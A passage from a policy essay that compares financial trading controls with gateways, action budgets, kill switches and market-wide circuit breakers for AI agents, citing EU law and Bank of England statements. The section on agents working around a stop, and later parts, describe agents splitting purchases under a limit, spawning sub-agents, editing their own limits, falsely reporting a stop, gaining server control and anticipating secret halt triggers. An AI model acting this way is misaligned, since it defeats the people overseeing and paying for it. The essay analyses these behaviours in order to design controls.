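| $5,000 a day, confirmed purchases only | 154 | $13,860 | 15 minutes 24 seconds |
| $5,000 a day, including pending purchases | 55 | $4,950 | 5 minutes 30 seconds |
| Purchases made compared with purchases requested | 1 | $90 | 6 seconds |

When the gateway that counts only confirmed purchases acts, 99 purchases worth $8,910 are still pending, the agent's equivalent of resting orders. A kill switch that also cancelled them would bring the cost back to $4,950, but only if the supplier accepted the cancellations. Cutting the confirmation time to one minute would also help, limiting the agent to 64 purchases, for $5,760.

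Counting pending actions toward a limit can block legitimate ones. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) tests controls on trading agents in a simulated market and finds that a cap on the total size of their resting orders closes a gap that other controls leave. The cap's usefulness depends partly on how much legitimate trading it prevents. A purchasing agent's gateway has more reason than a broker to count pending orders at full value, because suppliers normally complete the orders they receive. It should still remove failed orders from the total promptly.

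Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. The last row of the table uses this kind of check. The employee asked for one subscription, so the gateway refuses the second purchase. The gateway must get this number from the employee, because if the agent misread the request as 100 subscriptions and recorded that figure itself, the check would approve all 100.

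A test for duplicates would also catch this loop, but it might refuse a genuine order from a colleague who needs the same service. Some instructions contain no number. If the employee tells the agent to buy whatever computing capacity the website needs, the gateway has nothing to compare the purchases with, so the daily limit becomes the main protection.

### Actions without a common unit

A broker can express everything a customer does in dollars, so one threshold covers thousands of different orders. An AI agent's actions, such as making a $90 payment, deleting a file and sending an email, have no common unit. A limit of 100 tool calls a day would count reading a web page the same as deleting a customer database. A points system could give them different weights, but the weights would be guesses, and an agent could do serious harm while staying under its limit. Meelod similarly objects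 that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, whereas the right limit for an agent depends on where it works.

The company can set a separate budget for each kind of action. The market access rule already does some of this, because its checks for order size, duplicate orders and forbidden securities do not depend on a dollar total. For irreversible actions, the budget can be zero unless a person approves. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* and the cybersecurity agencies both recommend human approval for such actions.

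Separate budgets can still miss a harmful combination of actions. An agent with permission to read customer files and email suppliers can leak a file by using each permission once. The gateway could hold all outside emails once the agent has opened a confidential file, but somebody has to think of that rule first. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, before counting longer sequences. Budgets therefore only partly answer this objection, because they limit how often an agent can act but do much less to limit the combined effect of its actions.

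### Many routes around one gateway

The market access rule requires brokers to check every order they send to a US exchange, but no comparable law requires all of an agent's tool calls to pass through one point. An agent that cannot use the company's payment tool might open the supplier's website in a browser, write a script that contacts the supplier directly or ask another agent to buy the service. A limit on the payment tool would not block any of these routes. In the 2026 incidents, agents reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

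A company can create its own gateway by controlling what the agent needs to act. If only the gateway holds the card number and passwords, the agent cannot bypass it by paying through the browser. Venables would build controls into the payment gateway or ordering system so that they apply to every agent, including one from an outside supplier. A company card with a $5,000 limit works the same way, because the limit applies no matter which program enters the card number.

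Order limits and kill switches are easier to apply to an agent's payments than to its other actions, because money has to leave through an account the company controls, while information can leave through any outside connection. The cybersecurity agencies suggest requiring approval before an agent sends data out of the network, and issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when the agent needs them.

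But nothing forces a company to do any of this. Competition may push companies that sell agents to leave checks out, as the SEC feared it would among brokers. A company has good reason to limit purchases it pays for, but less reason to prevent harm to other people. Private gateways can protect the firms that build them, while the market access rule also protected everyone who traded with a careless firm.

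Venables also said nobody has settled how a company should tell an outside supplier that it has blocked the supplier's agent. A broker's customer can call after a refusal, but an agent that receives only an error message may keep trying, like the one buying the data service.

### What counts as a wrong email

Software can catch a wrong price by comparing it with the current quote, but it has no similar benchmark for an email. For example, a $900 refund offer may be correct or a costly error, depending on the customer's contract. Meelod gives harder examples, such as biased screening of job applicants or a misleading medical summary, where the harm builds up slowly and no single action looks abnormal. The agent might handle thousands of cases before anyone could measure the harm.

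Trading controls limit how many orders go out, how large they are and how quickly they accumulate, but they usually don't recognise a wrong order, such as a sale prompted by a fake headline. An email gateway can apply many of the same limits to an AI agent. It can count recipients, refuse to send the same text to a thousand addresses and hold messages to people the company has never contacted. Those checks would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but not a single polite email that promised the wrong refund.

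To catch single errors, a company can delay each action or ask a person to approve it. If the gateway holds each outside email for ten minutes, staff can cancel it before it goes out, as they could a resting order. Someone who spends 30 seconds approving each of 200 emails a day needs an hour and 40 minutes, and may soon approve them without reading, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings. If the gateway forwards only the ten emails that mention money, the same person needs five minutes and has more reason to pay attention.

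The cybersecurity agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against company policy before the first agent acts. The second agent can judge meaning, which a numerical limit can't do, but it reintroduces the unpredictability that the fixed rules were meant to prevent, and the same misleading text might fool both agents. A company would do better to let the second agent hold an email than to let it override a fixed limit. None of these stops is enough for slow harms such as biased screening. Somebody has to examine the results over weeks or months and then decide whether the agent should continue.

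### An agent that works around the stop

An AI agent with a task to finish may look for a way around a refusal, which Knight's router never did. If the gateway blocks a $1,200 purchase, the agent can split it into three purchases of $400. It might also start other agents with their own budgets, change the limit, or falsely report that it has stopped. The cybersecurity agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and some of the agents in the 2026 incidents disguised their commands. On this view, the trading precedent fails at the most important point, because brokers designed their checks to catch mistakes and never had to contain software that resisted those checks.

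People in finance work around controls, as Citigroup's staff did in 2018 when they split up an order that had been refused. The market access rule does not let customers run the checks on their own orders, because whoever sends an order may not want the limit to work.

Simple rules can block several of the ways an agent might get around its limits. The three $400 purchases still add $1,200 to the daily total. Any others the agent starts should share its original $5,000 budget, since ten new agents with $5,000 each could spend $50,000. The cybersecurity agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own permissions and automatically restrict those permissions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. A company could treat repeated refusals as a sign of such behaviour and end the task after the third. The company should stop the agent by cancelling its credentials and shutting down its process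 from outside, because neither step requires the agent's cooperation.

These measures assume that the gateway is secure. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a server in 2026, and an agent that did the same to the gateway could remove every limit on it. The trading record contains no evidence of how well a control survives such an attack. The agencies recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, but a test reveals only the methods the agent tries during it. The objection holds for agents with strong hacking skills, but it is much weaker for an ordinary purchasing agent that cannot run its own programs and reaches the outside world only through the gateway.

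### The stop button in European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*, including amendments up to July 2026). The system must then halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

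Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system either to build in oversight measures, where technically feasible, or to identify measures for the organisation that uses it to put in place. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting it operates in, so a more autonomous agent needs stronger oversight. However, the article sets no time limit for the stop to take effect.

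Article 14 also leaves out two controls that mattered in trading. It requires a stop that a person can operate, but sets no limit that triggers one automatically. Someone who pressed the button after 15 minutes would be too late to prevent about 150 of the $90 purchases. Article 14 also doesn't mention pending actions, whereas the EU's rules for algorithmic traders require a firm to be able to cancel its open orders.

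Article 14 does not define "safe state", though the term might cover pending actions. An agent might be moving a company's staff from one payroll provider to another. If someone stops it after it closes the old account but before it opens the new one, nobody gets paid. A trading algorithm stopped halfway through a hedge presents the same problem. The designer has to decide in advance where the agent can safely pause, or who will finish the job by hand.

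Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An agent that buys office software would probably not count as high-risk.

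Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the requirement unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption could be hard to apply to agents, which may receive a new model or a new tool every few months. If regulators treat such updates as significant, most older agents will soon have to comply. If they don't, an agent could change a great deal and remain exempt.

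European standards bodies are drafting standards for human oversight and logging of AI systems. The German institute DIN published the oversight draft, listed as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on August 7 and took comments until October 7. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for the same draft, describes requirements and guidance for suppliers in any sector, so the draft is not specific to agents. The companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Both drafts could still change.

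A standard on quality management is further along and became applicable on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Quality management concerns how a supplier organises its work, so it cannot replace a working stop mechanism.

The cybersecurity agencies' joint guidance is specific to AI agents, but it is voluntary. It recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task, and that the agent stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. It also recommends rate limits that interrupt tasks that run for too long. The agencies leave each organisation to set its own limits, and they advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

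## Halting many AI agents at once

A gateway can limit a purchasing agent to spending $5,000 a day, but it cannot detect problems caused by thousands of agents doing the same reasonable thing at once. Suppose savers let agents move their money to whichever bank looks safest. If a rumour spreads about one bank, each agent with money there makes a single transfer, well within its limits, and the bank could lose much of its funding in minutes.

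Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a similar worry at the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system. According to the article, widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. A circuit breaker suits this kind of problem because it pauses everyone without first finding out who is at fault.

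### A circuit breaker for an economy of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that very general abilities may first appear in groups of specialised agents that hire one another, before any single agent has them. Testing each agent separately would then miss the danger. The paper therefore proposes that agents interact inside a sandbox, a controlled environment whose operator can check and block anything that goes in or out.

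An automatic circuit breaker inside the sandbox might respond when agents suddenly deal with one another more often, when one group takes an unusual share of the resources, or when agents create new tools unusually fast. The responses would range from higher costs and rate limits to a pause on all non-essential activity. The milder ones could apply to particular agents or to one part of the market.

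A halt would automatically start an investigation, and full operation could resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. By contrast, when a 7% fall in prices halts US share trading, trading resumes whether or not anyone knows what caused the fall.

Agents can also pass work to other agents, so stopping the first one may leave the rest running. The proposal calls for records of every sub-task that an agent starts or delegates. Such records could have helped OpenAI's staff in July 2026, when they needed ten days to find and shut down all the related models. Each agent, including any created by another agent, would also have an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner, which would work much like a firm's identifiers at an exchange.

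The passage on circuit breakers gives no figures for the thresholds, and the researchers are writing about a future network of agents. The plan also depends on the sandbox, but agents are useful only if they can affect something outside it, and every channel to the outside is a possible route for harm. The researchers call this the "leakage problem" and recommend first testing several designs on narrow, controllable uses.

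### What central bankers have said

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of a collective halt in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on June 30, 2026. She said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. She listed three research questions: whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". She did not propose any such guardrail. She also said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

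Two days later, Computer Weekly (2026) reported the speech under the headline *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The headline is fair if "explores" means that the Bank is studying the question, but it could suggest that the Bank has a plan. Breeden was also describing a measure that would limit or stop trading across the whole market, which is closer to a circuit breaker than to the kill switches that exchanges offer to individual firms.

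Her circuit breaker would respond to faulty AI models, whereas existing ones respond to price moves, whatever the cause. If it halted only the agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them. If it halted everyone, it would add little to the present rules unless it acted earlier or on a different signal.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote about AI more generally in September. According to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), he wanted rigorous testing of models before and after release. He argued that regulators should learn from incidents and near misses, then establish "credible points of intervention". He thought formal regulation might follow but should not come first. Popowicz (2026) reported this under the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. The passages that The National quoted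 do not contain the term "kill switch", and a point of intervention could equally be a decision to delay a model's release.

In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (paraphrased in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter, the committee considers agents' use in the most important financial functions limited so far and wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

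### Testing a halt in a simulated market

The Bank had told Parliament in April that it was running simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on "herding", many traders making the same move together. In one of them, Project Logos, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The Bank is working on it with Germany's central bank and the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden gave no results, but said the aim was to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, and that such work could also explore remedies, including a halt.

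In a simulation, unlike in a real market, researchers can run the same crash with and without a halt. The 400-agent experiment described earlier included this comparison and showed that a halt can stop a herd. But all the agents were made to decide alike, so the result doesn't show how often real agents would form a herd.

Simulated portfolio managers also have far more freedom than most agents now in use. In October, the Bank and the FCA published a survey that 105 financial firms answered in full. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of those firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter reports that 46% used agents that can act within defined restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and 2% used agents with broad autonomy, with some firms using several kinds. About two of the 105 firms therefore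 reported using anything like the fully independent agents in such an experiment. The industry-wide share could be different, because the survey covers only the firms that took part.

Real trading agents would also have to get their orders past a broker's checks, and they would trade against people and older algorithms that may not react the same way. Both could make a crash less likely than in a simulation. A crash could be more likely if many firms build their agents on the same few models. Another difficulty, which Breeden mentioned, is that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. A useful experiment would vary the mix of models and the proportion of agents in the market to find when their common reactions start to move prices.

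### A signal to replace the share price

Falling prices trigger market-wide trading halts. Heavy selling lowers a share's price whatever the sellers' reasons, and exchanges publish that price continuously. AI agents' actions outside the markets produce no comparable public figure. The records of those actions are in the private logs of the companies that run the agents and the companies whose systems the agents act on.

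*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests transaction frequency as one signal. Suppose a payment platform serves 10,000 agents, each of which normally makes two payments an hour, for a total of 20,000. The platform pauses them all if payments rise to five times that rate.

| What happens | Payments an hour | Multiple of the usual rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes 500 agents repeat a payment every six seconds | 319,000 | 16 | Halt |
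| On a day of sales, every agent makes 20 payments an hour | 200,000 | 10 | False halt |
| Every agent moves its owner's savings out of the same bank | 30,000 | 1.5 | No halt |

The trigger stops the faulty agents, but it also stops ordinary shopping and misses the run on the bank. The platform could catch the run by adding a second trigger for the total amount of money leaving any one bank. But someone would have to think of that trigger in advance, and each new trigger causes more false halts.

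The usual rate of payments will also change as companies deploy more agents, so a trigger set at a fixed number of payments would go out of date, as the Dow's points triggers did, and probably faster.

The signal should come from the systems that receive the agents' requests, because the agents' own reports may be misleading. But each system records only part of the activity, so somebody would have to combine the counts, as with trading positions spread over several exchanges.

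Incident reports could help set the thresholds. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports would show which measurements had changed before an incident, though they would be written too late to trigger a halt.

### Where a halt could act and who could order it

US exchanges can all stop trading shares at once because there are few of them and they all receive the same halt message. How closely AI agents can match this depends on who runs them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, such as an insurer whose agents process claims. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment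 and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The available controls, and who can use them, differ between these situations.

A single organisation can halt all its own agents if it knows where they are running. The operator of a shared marketplace can require agents to accept a circuit breaker as a condition of entry, much as an exchange binds its members to its rules. The DeepMind proposal needs such an operator. On the open internet, a halt would have to act through something that many agents depend on, and each candidate covers only part of what they do.

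| Who acts | What they could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the agents | All its own agents | Other companies' agents |
| The operator of a marketplace | Dealings inside the marketplace | The same agents' actions elsewhere |
| A model provider | Agents that use models on its servers | Agents using other providers' models or downloaded copies |
| A bank or payment network | Payments through its accounts | Emails, file changes and payments by other routes |

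A model provider could stop the most agents at once, without the consent of the companies that run them. In the Financial Stability Report, the Bank's committee warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. Sharing a provider makes it easier for one fault to spread, but it also allows that provider to halt many agents together. The provider couldn't stop agents that run on downloaded models, which may be nearly as capable. Breeden cited an estimate that open-source models are only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones.

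Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter. A bank can do this without knowing which model an agent uses. But in the example of the rumour, the bank losing deposits would have an interest in blocking withdrawals even if its customers had good reason to want their money. A regulator would be a better judge of when to order a halt.

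A bank or payment network also has to tell agents from people. Otherwise it must either halt both or let through any agent that logs in as its owner. Legal 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with other regulators, the industry and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity and authority. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

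Even with working identifiers, someone needs the legal power to use them. Exchanges and financial regulators can already stop trading, and could probably use the same methods on trading agents. Agents that send emails or change files have no equivalent regulator. In Britain, the Chancellor asked the Financial Policy Committee in October to consider the risks from agentic applications, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), but this request did not give the committee power to order a halt. The FCA told Parliament that month that it wanted to make full use of its existing powers before seeking new ones over AI.

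No national authority could reach every agent. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, quote Bailey as saying that "AI does not stop at the borders". He was arguing for international cooperation on testing models, especially with China. A halt would need even closer cooperation, because it has to take effect in every country within minutes, while testing can take weeks.

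### What a false halt would cost

A stock market halt triggered by mistake delays trades by about 15 minutes. A pause on agents would interrupt many kinds of work at different stages, and some of that work, such as a change of payroll provider, would be unsafe to leave half finished. *Distributional AGI Safety* would exempt essential activity. Somebody would have to decide before the halt what counts as essential, and every company has a reason to want its own agents included.

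The length of a halt may matter more than the number of false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a circuit breaker checks agents' activity every hour and wrongly halts them one time in 1,000, or about nine times a year. Each hour of a halt costs businesses $1 million. A real chain of failures occurs every two years, and stopping it prevents $80 million of damage, an average of $40 million a year. The circuit breaker is worth having if each false halt lasts an hour, because false halts then cost about $9 million a year, but not if each lasts a day, which raises the cost to about $210 million. The rule for restarting agents therefore deserves as much attention as the trigger for halting them.

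If activity can resume only after an investigation, the halt has no set length. A false alarm may even take longer to resolve than a real one, because investigators must confirm that there is nothing to find. A fixed time limit prevents an open-ended halt, but agents may restart before anyone understands the problem, as happened when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July.

The DeepMind proposal sets a condition only for returning to full operation, so the operator could restart agents slowly before meeting it. After 15 minutes, for example, the operator could let every agent act at a tenth of its normal rate while the investigation continued. The problem would do less damage if it returned, and urgent work could still get through if the alarm was false. The milder responses also reduce the harm from false alarms, because many would lead to a temporary rate limit instead of a general pause.

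### Whether agents would rush to act first

The magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt, could also apply to AI agents. An agent told to finish a booking by noon would have a reason to hurry if it expected a halt, and copies of the same model might all hurry at the same moment.

A trigger based on activity would worsen this rush more than a price trigger does, because every hurried request counts towards the trigger. Suppose 1,000 agents each have ten requests left to send and normally send one a minute. The platform pauses all agents if it receives 5,000 requests in a minute. If 400 agents expect a pause and send all ten requests at once, the platform receives 4,600 requests in that minute and keeps running. If 500 do so, it receives 5,500 and pauses everyone, even though nothing was wrong before the agents hurried.

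A permanent cap of two requests a minute for each agent would prevent this, since the total could never exceed 2,000 a minute as long as new agents shared their creator's cap. Limits on individual agents are therefore still useful alongside a collective halt, because they make it harder for agents to trigger the halt by trying to avoid it.

The DeepMind researchers would also withhold details of the monitoring and oversight from the agents. That may help at first, but agents could learn the threshold from earlier halts. They could also take the milder responses as a warning, since a sudden increase in transaction costs suggests that a pause may be next. But the higher costs would make it more expensive to rush to act before the pause, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

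Keeping the rule for triggering a halt secret would also make it harder for companies that own the agents to plan safe stopping points. But a company that knew the rule would struggle to keep it from an agent that reads its files.

Researchers could test whether agents hurry to act before a halt by giving the same simulated agents a published trigger, a secret one and none at all. In the 2001 laboratory experiment, people hurried, but this did not make prices less accurate. Hurrying might do no such harm among agents either, but if the trigger counts requests, it could still cause the halt.
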